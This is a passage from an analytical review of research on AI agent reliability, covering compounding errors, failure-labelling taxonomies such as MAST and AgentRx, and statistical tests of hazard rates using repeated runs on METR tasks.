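A mistake can make later mistakes more likely, but by then the run already contains an error. If one error is enough to ruin a task, p^N can therefore still estimate the success rate well, provided that accuracy stays constant when all earlier steps are correct. The small models did not meet this condition, because their accuracy fell as runs got longer, even without earlier mistakes.

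Dependence between errors matters much more when the agent can repair its mistakes. If the first error makes further errors likely, the agent has less chance of getting back on course, so the assumption that it cannot recover becomes more realistic. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes a similar problem with tool use, where small models tended to repeat a call after seeing it fail. Several attempts within one run therefore offer less protection than the same number of independent attempts.

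The evidence from realistic tasks is less direct. Sinha and colleagues reviewed failed runs that other researchers had annotated, looking for agents that kept repeating or building on earlier mistakes. They estimated that 20% of failures resembled self-conditioning on GAIA, a test of general assistance, compared with 33% on an online shopping benchmark and 48% on ALFWorld, a text-based household environment. But an agent may keep making mistakes because the task is hard, rather than because it made the first one. Wang and colleagues raise the same problem about other studies in which failures follow earlier errors.

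The dictionary experiment also leaves out the outside environment that most agents work in, where a mistake can change a file or a customer's booking as well as the text the agent reads on the next step. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that the self-conditioning experiments used invented histories with no such environment. They therefore cannot separate the effect of reading about an error from the effect of working with its consequences.

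*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested the compounding formula on nine models, using 10,664 runs of four kinds of artificial task. Exponential decline fitted the results better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. But within the longer runs, average step accuracy fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last, whereas under the formula, step accuracy (p) would have stayed constant.

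In one of Mittal's tasks, models had to follow a hidden chain of links, choosing their own tool calls. Qwen2.5-72B followed two or four links every time and eight links 87% of the time, but sixteen links only 13% of the time. If its accuracy per step had been constant, it would have followed sixteen links about 76% of the time. Each length appears to have had only about 15 runs, but such a large fall is unlikely to be chance. It looks more like the sudden drops in HORIZON than like steady compounding. Mittal's projections to other benchmarks are less useful, because they give 42% success over eight steps from an average step accuracy of 61%, when 0.61⁸ is only about 2%.

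### How reasoning changed the result

Models that reason before they answer did much better in Sinha and colleagues' experiment. Qwen3 models with "thinking" mode on did not self-condition, and their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the right answer instead of continuing the existing pattern. They also suggest that each turn may be more like a fresh problem because the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns. In the traces the researchers read, the models did not refer back to their previous answers.

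Reasoning also allowed models to complete many more steps in a single turn. The researchers gave each model a whole list of words at once and measured the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not manage a list of four, while R1, its reasoning counterpart, managed more than 100. Among the leading models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If errors compounded independently, GPT-5's result would imply about one error in 10,000 steps. However, a model can in principle add parts of a list in parallel, so the task may not require 2,176 consecutive steps. Reasoning also helped a great deal when the models multiplied matrices instead, which is harder to do in parallel.

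Other remedies helped less. When the researchers told models to recheck their earlier total on every turn, the Gemma3 models improved at first but then ran out of space for their input. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved, because they made mistakes in the rechecking too. Taking a majority vote over several answers gave only a small gain. Deleting all but the most recent turns worked well, but only because this task requires only the latest total. In Mittal's tasks, shortening the history made performance decline faster. Agents that need their earlier work therefore cannot avoid the effect of old mistakes by deleting their history.

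The success of reasoning complicates the case for general unreliability. Adding reasoning removed self-conditioning and let models complete far longer tasks, much as we would expect if they had lacked a single ability. But reasoning is broader than abilities like remembering a constraint or confirming a recipient. It gives the model more computation for every step, so it can improve accuracy throughout the run.

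Sinha and colleagues also identified a more specific weakness, concluding that keeping track of the current state is the main source of error. Models were almost perfect over long runs when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two given numbers. Their accuracy declined slowly when they had to keep a running total of numbers supplied directly, and much faster when they also had to look up the numbers. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), which uses models from the same Qwen3 family, reports a similar result. Inserting blocks of extra text harmed performance on a counter that the model had to update at every step far more than it harmed performance on the rest of the work.

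These models can keep a correct total for several turns before they lose it, so they can track state, but not reliably. An analyst could still reasonably call state tracking a missing ability. Almost every step of a long task depends on it, so improving it might reduce errors throughout a run. That makes it a plausible bottleneck even though the errors look random.

### The cost of each further nine

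Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI and then led self-driving at Tesla for five years, has made the best-known practical argument about reliability. In an October 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he describes the development of self-driving cars as a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has the first nine, and each further nine (99%, then 99.9%, then 99.99%) takes about the same amount of work. He had a perfect ride in an early Waymo car around 2014, but still did not regard self-driving as finished more than a decade later. He expects the same pattern for software in which a mistake can do serious harm, such as code that protects people's personal data.

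Karpathy's claim fits well with the compounding formula. On a task of fixed length, an agent must cut its hazard about tenfold to go from 90% to 99% success, and about tenfold again to reach 99.9%. Each tenfold cut also makes its time horizon about ten times longer. If each nine takes the same effort, steady work would produce exponential growth in time horizons, like the growth METR observed. Ord calculates that at METR's doubling time of seven months, each extra nine would take about two years. Karpathy recalls getting through two or three nines in his five years at Tesla, which is a similar pace, though this is a rough recollection about cars and not a measurement of AI agents.

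He thinks agents lack more than reliability. Asked what was holding them back, he said they were not intelligent or multimodal enough, could not use computers properly, and lacked continual learning, so a user could not tell them something and expect them to remember it. He also compared current models to a brain with some parts missing, and said he could not see what in them corresponded to the hippocampus, a region involved in forming memories.

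These two positions are compatible because they concern different kinds of failure. Making an agent more reliable would help it with work it can already do some of the time, but would not give it a long-term memory.

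## Whether failure labels identify causes

The argument that agents lack particular abilities relies heavily on counts of failure labels. Those counts can change even when the agents' behavior doesn't, depending on which categories researchers use, whether they allow several labels for a run, and which part of the run they label.

### MAST and its 14 failure modes

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and Pan, 2025) introduced MAST, a failure taxonomy that many later studies reuse. It covers systems in which several language-model agents share a task by taking roles such as programmer and reviewer. The researchers read the records of more than 150 runs without a fixed list of categories and built categories from the problems that recurred, a method called grounded theory. Three annotators then labelled small batches of runs independently, compared their answers and revised the definitions.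 Once the list was stable, the researchers used OpenAI's o1 model to apply it to 1,642 runs.

Researchers often measure agreement between annotators with Cohen's kappa, κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the share of decisions on which two annotators agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree 90% of the time and chance would give 80%, κ is 0.5. The MAST annotators reached a κ of 0.88. The o1 judge reached 0.77 against the experts and agreed with them on 94% of individual decisions. Much of that 94% could arise by chance, because most of the 14 modes are absent from any given run. In the sample that Wang and colleagues labelled with MAST, which averages 2.9 modes per run, marking every mode absent would match their labels 79% of the time.

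Cemri and Pan put the 14 modes into three groups. System design issues, such as repeating steps or disobeying the task specification, make up 44% of the labels. Misalignment between agents accounts for 32% and poor verification for 24%. No single mode exceeds 16%, which seems to favour general unreliability over one missing ability, though the spread depends on how finely the researchers divided failures into modes. If they had treated stopping too early, skipping a check and checking wrongly as one mode, it would have been the largest, at 24%.

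These figures are shares of labels, which can differ greatly from shares of runs. In Wang and colleagues' sample of 95 runs, disobeying the task specification appears in 52% of runs but makes up only about 18% of labels. Incorrect verification accounts for about 16% of their labels, compared with 9% in Cemri and Pan's original data, while failing to recognise when to stop accounts for 2%, compared with 12%. The two studies used different systems and different annotators, and either could explain the gap. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) adds that several MAST modes can occur only where agents communicate, so the distribution depends partly on how the developer has arranged the agents.

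Cemri and Pan then used their findings to repair two systems. One was ChatDev, a simulated software company whose agents sometimes ended discussions too early. Clearer role instructions raised the number of programming tasks it completed from 8 of 32 (25%) to 11 (34%). A redesign that kept the agents revising until a senior agent was satisfied with the reviews raised it to 13 (41%). On HumanEval, an easier coding benchmark where ChatDev already scored about 90%, neither change added more than two percentage points.

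The other system solved maths problems. With GPT-4, adding a verification step to the prompt raised accuracy from 85% to 90%, but a new team with a separate verifying agent scored about the same as the original. The labels led to some useful changes, but most of the programming tasks still failed, and Cemri and Pan concluded that these failures need more complex solutions.

### One label with several causes

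Different causes can produce the same symptom. Cemri and Pan note that when an agent acts without a fact it needed, another agent may have withheld the fact, the first agent may have ignored it, or the fact may have dropped out of the conversation history. Each problem needs a different fix.

Wang and colleagues recorded both the MAST labels and the origin error for each run in their sample. The label "incorrect verification" applied to 44 runs, of which 16 began with a wrong decision, 16 with a fabrication, 6 with a garbled handoff between agents, 4 with a misread observation and 2 with a defective task description. A developer who saw only the label might build a better verifier, but it would have to trace the source of a claim in some runs and compare the work with the user's original request in others. Claude assigned both the labels and the origins, so a human check could change these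 counts.

The label "incorrect verification" also fits many successful runs. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* reports it in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash, and in 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B. No other failure mode in the MAST taxonomy separated failures from successes as well. But part of the difference follows from the definition, because an agent that approves its own wrong answer has verified it incorrectly, whatever caused the error.

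### Finding the decisive step

A label for the decisive step comes closer to identifying a cause, because it depends on what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs by multi-agent systems. In 126 of the runs, which last at most ten steps, an algorithm assembled a team of agents for the question. The other 58, which last between 5 and 130 steps, come from Magentic-One, a hand-crafted system whose orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files and write code.

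The definition starts with a failed run τ in which agent i makes a mistake at step t. We replace that mistake with a correct action, keep everything before it, and adjust the later actions "accordingly to ensure correctness". This gives a modified run τ^(i,t). With Z = 1 for failure and Z = 0 for success, the mistake is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ^(i,t)) = 0

If a run contains several decisive mistakes, the earliest one gets the label.

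After correcting a mistake, this definition also adjusts the later actions so that the agent makes no more mistakes, whereas a real agent might make another and still fail. Taken literally, the definition makes the first mistake in almost any run decisive, even one that the agent later repaired, because a perfect continuation from that point would succeed. It therefore assumes that correcting one error would be enough, which is the point on which the two views of agent failure disagree.

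Zhang and colleagues had three experts read the logs and judge which mistake had been the most serious, without rerunning the agents. The experts spent 84 hours in total and were unsure about 15–30% of their first answers, which they settled by discussion. The researchers then tested whether language models could find the same agents and steps as the experts.

| | Algorithm-generated: agent | Algorithm-generated: step | Hand-crafted: agent | Hand-crafted: step |
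|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 29% | 19% | 12% | 4% |
| GPT-4o, best of three methods (2025) | 54% | 26% | 55% | 9% |
| Leading methods (August 2026) | 71% | 55% | 72% | 29% |

GPT-4o was much better at finding the responsible agent than the decisive step. When it read the whole log of an algorithm-generated run at once, it found the step less often than random guessing would. Accuracy has improved considerably since then. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports the step accuracies in the last row of the table for its method with Claude Opus 5. Much of the gain comes from better models. Simply asking Opus 5 about one step at a time finds the labelled step in 42% of the algorithm-generated runs and 26% of the hand-crafted ones.

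Accuracy on the hand-crafted runs is low partly because researchers disagree about which step is the critical one. Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTRX*, annotated 44 of these runs again, using a different definition of the critical step. They chose the same step as Zhang and colleagues in only 16 runs, or 36%. The two groups of human annotators agreed with each other only slightly more often than the best automated method agreed with one of them.

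Other papers also differ in which step they try to identify. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) looks for the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure, while *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) looks for the step at which the failure becomes unrecoverable. If an agent makes the mistake that causes the failure at step 3 and loses its last chance to correct it at step 20, the first definition would label step 3 and the second would label step 20.

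Accuracy can also overstate how well a method identifies the step that caused a failure. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) identifies the position of the step labelled as decisive as the main confound. If decisive steps tend to fall early, a method can score well by guessing an early step without using the log's content. The paper therefore reports how much a method improves on guesses based on position alone.

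### Putting known errors into successful runs

*ReCast* (2026) describes a newer dataset, Who&When Pro, built by inserting a controlled error into each of a set of successful runs and keeping only the runs that failed as a result. The dataset contains 12,326 failed runs with 18 kinds of error. Because the researchers know where they inserted each error and that the run had succeeded without it, these labels are better evidence of a cause than a reader's judgement.

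Controlled errors can be much easier to locate than natural ones. *CoEvo-RSI* leaves out the single-agent runs because accuracy on them is already close to its ceiling. *BLADE* (2026) had to remove metadata that revealed where the errors were, so an evaluation that left it in could overstate accuracy. Even with controlled errors, some runs have several acceptable answers, as *DeFA* (2026) notes.

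Inserted errors also cannot show how often each kind of error occurs naturally, since the researchers chose which ones to insert. And because agents behave differently from one attempt to the next, a run could fail after a harmless insertion. If an agent normally succeeds on 75% of attempts, about a quarter of its runs will fail even when researchers insert a harmless change at the start and let it continue freely. To tell whether an inserted error caused a failure, they would have to repeat the continuation with and without the error.

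### Nine categories of unrecoverable failure

Barke and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, label the first failure from which a run never recovers. They show why recovery matters with a Magentic-One run in which Who&When's label places the failure at step 3, where the web-browsing agent could not open the documents it needed. The orchestrator got past that problem by switching to the file-reading agent. The run became unrecoverable only later, after an error involving a made-up file or path.

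The dataset has 115 failed runs from retail customer service, incident handling in live computer systems, and Magentic-One's web and file tasks. The annotators marked every failure in each run, then worked backwards from the end to find the critical one. They sorted the critical failures into nine categories.

| Critical failure | Retail | Incidents | Websites and files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring instructions or the agreed plan | 10% | 24% | 18% |
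| Inventing or altering information | 0% | 10% | 9% |
| Making an invalid tool call | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Misinterpreting a tool's output | 24% | 33% | 34% |
| Misunderstanding the user's goal | 24% | 0% | 9% |
| Lacking information from the user | 28% | 19% | 0% |
| Having no tool for the request | 7% | 0% | 7% |
| Running into a safety or access restriction | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Losing connection to a system | 3% | 14% | 2% |

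Misinterpreting a tool's output is common in all three kinds of work, so it is plausibly a shared weakness. But the last four categories, which account for 30% to 38% of failures in each column, mostly concern the request or the agent's surroundings. A more capable model might avoid some of these failures, for example by asking the user for missing information, but it could not call a tool that does not exist.

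Choosing one critical failure per run also leaves out the run's other failures. The Magentic-One runs contain an average of 6.7 failures each, and 68% contain at least two. Two agents could have the same critical failures even if one made a single mistake per run and the other made ten.

To automate the labelling, AgentRx turns the tool descriptions, any written policy and the trajectory into rules that software or a language model can check. In one example, an agent reports 11 available T-shirt options, and AgentRx generates a rule that recounts the options in the tool's output and compares the totals. AgentRx then gives a judging model a list of the broken rules with the evidence for each.

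With GPT-5 as the judge, the best version of this method raised step accuracy on the retail runs from 32% to 54%, and category accuracy from 25% to 40%. On the incident runs, which typically last only three steps, step accuracy rose from 81% to 83% and category accuracy from 54% to 60%. On the full set of Magentic-One runs, the judge found the critical step 32% of the time with the method, no better than without it, and category accuracy was 37%. Even in the best of these settings, the judge put about 40% of failures in the wrong category.

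### The content filter in the raw logs

Wang and colleagues annotated Magentic-One runs from Who&When and found that many ended the same way. The orchestrator called its model to update a record of the agents' progress, and the model provider's content filter rejected the call. The orchestrator crashed, and the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

A text search of all 184 raw logs found this crash in 26 of the 58 hand-crafted runs (45%) and in none of the algorithm-generated ones. In 25 of the 26, the harness supplied the final answer. Human annotators blamed the orchestrator in only 4 of those 25 runs and another agent, usually the web surfer, in the other 21. Because the search matched fixed text, this result does not depend on how a model or a person interpreted the runs.

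Some of the 21 labels may still be right, because an agent may have made a run unrecoverable before the filter stopped it. In their own sample, Wang and colleagues attributed eight failures to an earlier error and recorded a harness fault as a second, independent cause. But the crash removed any chance for the agents to recover, so no one can tell from the logs whether the earlier mistakes alone would have made the runs fail.

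Wang and colleagues say that neither lists of symptoms nor labels for the responsible agent can represent this failure. AgentRx does have a suitable category, safety and access restrictions, but its annotators seem to have used it sparingly. They sampled 44 of the 58 hand-crafted runs, so at least 12 of the sampled runs must have contained the crash. They assigned 9 runs to that category and 1 to system failure, so at least 2 of the crashed runs got a different label.

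These crashes fit neither explanation of agent failure well. The model did not lack an ability such as planning, and the agents did not all happen to make a mistake at the same point. A developer could fix the fault in the harness, for instance by handling the rejected call and letting the orchestrator continue. A developer relying on a chart of responsible agents would instead conclude that the web surfer needs improving.

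### Comparing the schemes

The definitions in MAST, AgentRx, HORIZON and Wang and colleagues' list of origins would probably give these labels to four simple errors.

| Error | MAST | AgentRx | HORIZON | Origin in Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent filters for new items, then chooses a refurbished one | Disobeying the task specification | Ignoring instructions or the plan | Catastrophic forgetting | Wrong decision |
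| The agent gives a tool placeholder text instead of an access key | Missing verification | Inventing information | Planning error | Fabrication |
| The agent miscounts the products in a tool's output | Missing verification | Misinterpreting a tool's output | False assumption | Misread observation |
| The agent stops before finishing the job | Premature termination | Ignoring instructions or the plan | Planning error | Wrong decision |

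An annotator could defend other choices in several of these cells. For example, the placeholder key could also count as an invalid tool call in AgentRx. This makes comparisons between schemes even less reliable.

Some schemes have no category for a kind of failure that dominates another scheme's results. AgentRx and HORIZON have no category for poor verification, so their charts would show no verification failures even for an agent that never checked its work. MAST has no planning category, although planning is the largest category in HORIZON. Comparing the MAST and HORIZON charts therefore gives little evidence of whether agents are worse at planning or at checking. Who&When Pro has categories for both, as well as for perception, reasoning, action and coordination, but its labels reflect the errors that its creators inserted.

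To compare two agents, researchers would have to label both sets of trajectories again with the same definitions. Converting the logs to a common format would not be enough. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review of 90 studies, concluded that records with the same structure can have different meanings, and found that a detailed log may still lack the evidence an analyst needs.

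### Agreement and usefulness for repairs

Defenders of labelling can cite substantial agreement between annotators. Besides the MAST results, *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* reports a κ of 0.61 between its two experts and 0.84 between people and the judging model. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators reached a κ of 0.62 on the main category of failure, and all three chose the same point in the run 74% of the time. Since each run has many points to choose from, their agreement on the point is good evidence that they were responding to something real in the trajectories.

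Agreement on failure labels is less reliable when researchers use different judges. *MAESTRO* (2026) gave three additional models the same answers and failure definitions, and their labels for the detailed cause could still differ. Even perfect agreement would show only that annotators apply a definition consistently. They might all agree that a verifier approved a wrong answer without knowing whether a better verifier would have prevented the failure.

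Developers can use failure labels without treating them as exact causes. *Repair or Resample?* links each of its four categories to a type of repair and asks annotators for the earliest point at which a developer could act. It states that the categories are meant to show where to intervene rather than why the task failed. Labels used this way can help even when there was an earlier error. For example, if agents often pass invented facts to one another, requiring a source for every stored fact could reduce failures whether or not the invention was the first error.

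Labels can also be more accurate in total than in individual runs. In Who&When, all three of Zhang and colleagues' methods correctly identified the web surfer as the agent that human annotators had blamed most often, despite many mistakes on individual runs. Random mistakes can cancel out in a total, but systematic ones do not. The web surfer also received most of the blame in runs that the content filter had ended.

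### What a chart of label shares can show

A chart of label shares can help a developer decide which trajectories to read first. It is most informative when only the agent changes and the tasks, harness, categories and annotators stay the same. If a new version of the agent gets a label in far fewer runs under those conditions, that is some evidence that it makes that kind of mistake less often.

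The percentage of failures given each label can mislead, because the percentages add up to 100% however many runs fail. Suppose an agent fails 60 out of 100 runs, 30 because of planning errors and 30 because of tool errors. With a better model, it fails only 30 runs, of which 20 are because of planning errors and 10 because of tool errors. The share of failures caused by planning errors has risen from 50% to 67%, even though the number of them has fallen by a third. A chart of the number of failures per 100 runs would show the improvement.

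Such a chart would still not show how many failed runs would succeed if the developer removed one kind of error. In 34 of the 95 runs that Wang and colleagues annotated, a second, independent fault contributed to the failure, so correcting the first might not have been enough. To find out, a developer has to correct the fault and run the agent again, preferably several times.

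## Whether an agent fails the same tasks on every attempt

An agent that lacks an ability should fail the same tasks every time, so researchers can learn something about why it failed by running a task again. They only need to record whether each attempt passes or fails, so the result does not depend on how anyone labels a transcript.

### Two agents that both score 50%

Suppose one agent always solves the same half of its tasks and never solves the others, while a second has a 50% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Both have an average score of 50%. The first agent's pass^2 and pass^4 are also 50%, while the second's are 25% and about 6%.

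In general, if an agent solves task i with probability pᵢ and its attempts are independent, pass^k is the average of pᵢᵏ over all the tasks. For two attempts, this gives

pass^2 = (average score)² + variance of pᵢ across tasks

The variance is at its maximum for the first agent and zero for the second, so pass^2 measures how much an agent's success rate varies between tasks. If y of an agent's n runs on a task succeed, the usual estimate of pass^2 for that task is y(y − 1) / (n(n − 1)), the share of pairs of runs in which both succeeded. For example, an agent that passes three out of four runs gets 0.5.

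A third agent might solve half of the tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Its average score is also 50%, and its pass^2 is 41%, much closer to the first agent's result than to the second's. Yet it can do every task some of the time. If it attempted each of its harder tasks three times, it would fail all three attempts on about 73% of them, and an observer could easily conclude that it could not do those tasks. Even ten failures in ten attempts are weak evidence that an agent can never do a task, because an agent with a 26% chance of success would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time.

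Consistent failure shows that a task is too hard for the agent, but not which ability the agent lacks, if any. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from errors has a 0.7% chance of completing a 500-step task. It has a 94% chance of failing ten attempts in a row, even though it can do every step. But if an agent passes a task even once, it must have every ability the task requires, unless it passed by luck or through a flaw in the scoring. Repeated runs are therefore better at ruling out a completely missing ability than at confirming one.

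### How often METR's repeated runs agree

METR's data include several runs by each AI on most tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the AI either passed every run or failed every run, compared with the 60% or so they would have expected if the runs had been independent.

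Independence has a specific meaning here. Nguyen and Fithian first fitted a curve that predicts the chance of success from only two things, which AI is making the attempt and how long the task takes a person:

log(p / (1 − p)) = αⱼ − β log₂ t

Here αⱼ is the ability of AI j, t is the time the task takes a human, and β is the same for every AI. In this model, each run is a separate coin toss with that chance of success, so two runs on the same task have the same outcome no more often than two runs on different tasks of the same length.

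The expected 60% therefore already includes the agreement that comes from task length. GPT-4, with a time horizon of about four minutes, would fail almost every attempt at a day-long task whichever view of agent failure is right. The additional agreement must come from something else. Some half-hour tasks are much harder for AIs than others, so an AI tends to pass every run on some and fail every run on others.

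A missing ability could make a task harder in this way, but so could a larger number of difficult steps. The 83% figure also includes tasks the AI passed every time, so it is not the share of tasks the AI failed every time.

One way to look for missing abilities would be to check whether the same tasks are hard for every AI. If each AI has its own gaps, different AIs should consistently fail different tasks. Nguyen and Fithian allow for this in a more detailed statistical model. They give each task a difficulty shared by all the AIs, then add a correlation between runs by the same AI on the same task, because shared difficulty does not fully describe how a particular AI will do. The comparison of 83% with 60% combines these two effects, so it cannot show how much of the agreement is specific to one AI.

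### Consistency on assistant and customer-service tasks

Agents look much less consistent in Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. The researchers ran 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times per task. They used 165 general-assistance tasks from GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench whose answers other researchers had verified. They measured outcome consistency as

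C = average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)²

where p̂ is the share of the five runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if the agent always passes or always fails, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. The first agent in the earlier example would score 1. The second would score about 0.2 rather than zero, because five tosses of a fair coin rarely split evenly and can never do so exactly.

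Rabanser and colleagues found low outcome consistency in every model, and the newest models did not reliably do better on both benchmarks. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero wherever they could, but ran reasoning models at their defaults because those models do not offer that setting. Even at zero, small rounding differences in the hardware can change a model's output and make runs of the same task diverge. Across such runs, agents chose similar kinds of action but took them in different orders, which suggests that much of the variation lies in how they organise the work.

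The choice of tasks probably explains part of the gap between this result and METR's. METR's tasks vary so much in difficulty, and its models in ability, that many pairings of model and task are hopeless or trivial. A benchmark with a narrower range of difficulty has more tasks that an agent can sometimes do. An estimate of how random agents are therefore depends on the tasks as well as the agents.

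Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a problem. A simpler possible explanation is that a weak model gets a perfect consistency score on any task it always fails. A better model that solves the same task half the time gets a lower consistency score despite performing better. Low consistency can therefore mean that an agent has partly acquired an ability, which fits neither a complete lack of that ability nor errors that are equally likely on every task.

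### The claim that hazards decline

Repeated runs also bear on the dispute about the hazard. Ord gave up his constant hazard for a declining one in early 2026, following work by Fergus Hamilton, who had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull curve:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

The number s sets the time scale, and κ sets how the hazard changes over time. The hazard is constant when κ is 1 and declines when κ is below 1. According to Zhao, Hamilton found κ values of 0.6 to 0.9 for state-of-the-art models and about 0.37 for people.

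With a declining hazard, an agent does worse than Ord's original formula predicts on tasks shorter than its time horizon, and better on longer ones. For example, an agent with a one-hour horizon and a κ of 0.7 would complete 65% of half-hour tasks, compared with 71% under a constant hazard, and 16% of four-hour tasks, compared with 6%. If the hazard really declined within each task, an agent that got through the first hour would be less likely to fail in the second. That would be hard to reconcile with the idea that early mistakes make later ones more likely.

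Zhao objects that these curves compare different tasks, not different stages of the same task. In the earlier example, half the tasks have a half-life of 30 minutes and the other half 10 hours, so nearly all of the agent's successes on long tasks come from the group with the 10-hour half-life. The combined curve therefore appears to show a declining hazard, even though the hazard is constant within each task.

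METR's curve is S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the time horizon. Zhao proves that whenever β is 1 or less, some mixture of tasks with different constant hazards produces exactly this curve. Tasks with rising hazards can produce it too. Zhao also simulated tasks, each with a constant hazard, and fitted a Weibull curve to the results. The fitted κ was 0.53, which misleadingly suggests a steeply declining hazard. Hamilton's values are therefore compatible with declining, constant or rising hazards within tasks, and more data of the same kind would not show which is correct.

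### What a second run adds

If the hazard is constant, two attempts at a 97-minute task carry the same total risk of failure as one attempt at a 194-minute task. In the mixture of easy and hard tasks above, the agent completes 50% of 97-minute tasks on a single run. It succeeds twice in a row on about 41% of them, and it completes about 41% of 194-minute tasks on a single run.

Repeating a task and doubling its length carry different risks if the hazard changes during the task. If the hazard declines, repeating the task is riskier, because the agent has to get through the dangerous beginning twice. If the hazard rises, doubling the length is riskier, because the extra time comes at the end, when the hazard is highest.

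Zhao turns this into a test by writing the chance of success on a task of length t as

p = exp(−Z(t/s)^k)

Here Z is the difficulty of the particular task, and k describes the hazard within it, which declines if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. The chance that two independent runs both succeed is p², or exp(−2Z(t/s)^k). Multiplying t by 2^(1/k) in the formula for one run gives the same result. If S(t) is the success rate on single runs and m₂(t) is pass^2 for tasks of length t, then

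m₂(t) = S(2^(1/k) × t)

On a chart whose horizontal axis shows x = log₂ t, so that each unit is a doubling of task length, the relation becomes

m₂(x) = S(x + 1/k)

The pass^2 curve is the single-run curve shifted by 1/k doublings. A shift of one doubling implies a constant hazard, a larger shift implies a declining one, and a smaller shift implies a rising one. If the agent always solved some tasks and always failed the rest, the shift would be zero.

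The test relies on several assumptions that METR's data cannot confirm. Runs of the same task must be independent, given the task's difficulty. The mix of easy and hard tasks must be the same at every length, and so must any relation between a task's difficulty and the number of times METR reran it. The single-run curve must also have METR's shape. To interpret k as a change during a task, we also have to assume that a one-hour task is like the first hour of a longer one.

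The independence assumption could easily be wrong. If a server fault ruined several runs that started together, they would agree for reasons unrelated to the task, and the shift would look too small. Zhao therefore repeated the comparison using only runs from different batches, which had started more than an hour apart.

### What the shift shows for frontier models

Zhao applied the test to METR's original suite and to its later, larger one. In the main analyses of both suites, no model's 95% confidence interval for 1/k lay entirely above 1, so there was no evidence of declining hazards. For many of the strongest models, the whole interval lay below 1, which suggests that their hazards rise. The table shows how many of the models with a time horizon of at least 100 minutes had an interval entirely below 1.

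| Data used | Original suite | Later suite |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 models | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks on which METR timed people | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated human times | Too little data | 0 of 6 |

The clearest results come from comparing different batches in the original suite. The estimates of 1/k range from 0.24 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to 0.43 for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5's estimate is 0.30, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.54. At that estimate, GPT-5 is as likely to succeed twice at a task as to succeed once at a task about 23% longer. With a constant hazard, the longer task would have to be twice as long as the shorter one.

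The results from the later suite depend on how METR obtained the human times. Nguyen and Fithian explain that METR had no usable timings for 29% of the suite's tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead. When Zhao used only the tasks with measured times, or only those with estimated times, no frontier model's interval lay wholly below 1. Smaller sets of tasks give wider intervals, which could explain part of this change. But the median of 1/k across all eligible models also rose, from 0.66 with every task to 0.78 with measured times and 0.98 with estimated times, although fewer models were eligible for the last figure. Zhao suggests that errors in the human times or differences between the kinds of task might be responsible, but could not identify the cause.

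These intervals also don't correct for the number of models and analyses, so some could fall below 1 by chance. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Zhao acknowledges using AI assistants for much of the mathematical derivation and then checking their work.

A simpler statistic supports the same conclusion. Zhao cites an analysis by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría of the task length at which models have a 50% chance of succeeding on all four of four attempts. On average, that length was about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary time horizon, depending on the suite. Under a constant hazard, it would be 4 times shorter, whatever the mix of easy and hard tasks.

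If the frontier results are right, two explanations remain. The agent's chance of failing at any given moment may rise during a task, as it would if mistakes made further mistakes more likely. Sinha and colleagues observed something like this in models that answered without reasoning. Alternatively, the time a task takes a person may be a poor measure of its difficulty for an AI. A task that takes a person twice as long may be more than twice as demanding for the agent, even if the agent's chance of failing at any given moment stays constant during the task.

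There is independent evidence that difficulty for AIs does not rise steadily with the time a task takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks but rises with task length outside that range. Increasing a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes it harder to infer a rising hazard from human times alone, but it does not establish the second reading.

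To choose between the readings, Zhao proposes running agents repeatedly on the same task at several lengths, such as the first quarter, the first half and the whole task. METR's data include each task at only one length.

### Long and short runs of the same task

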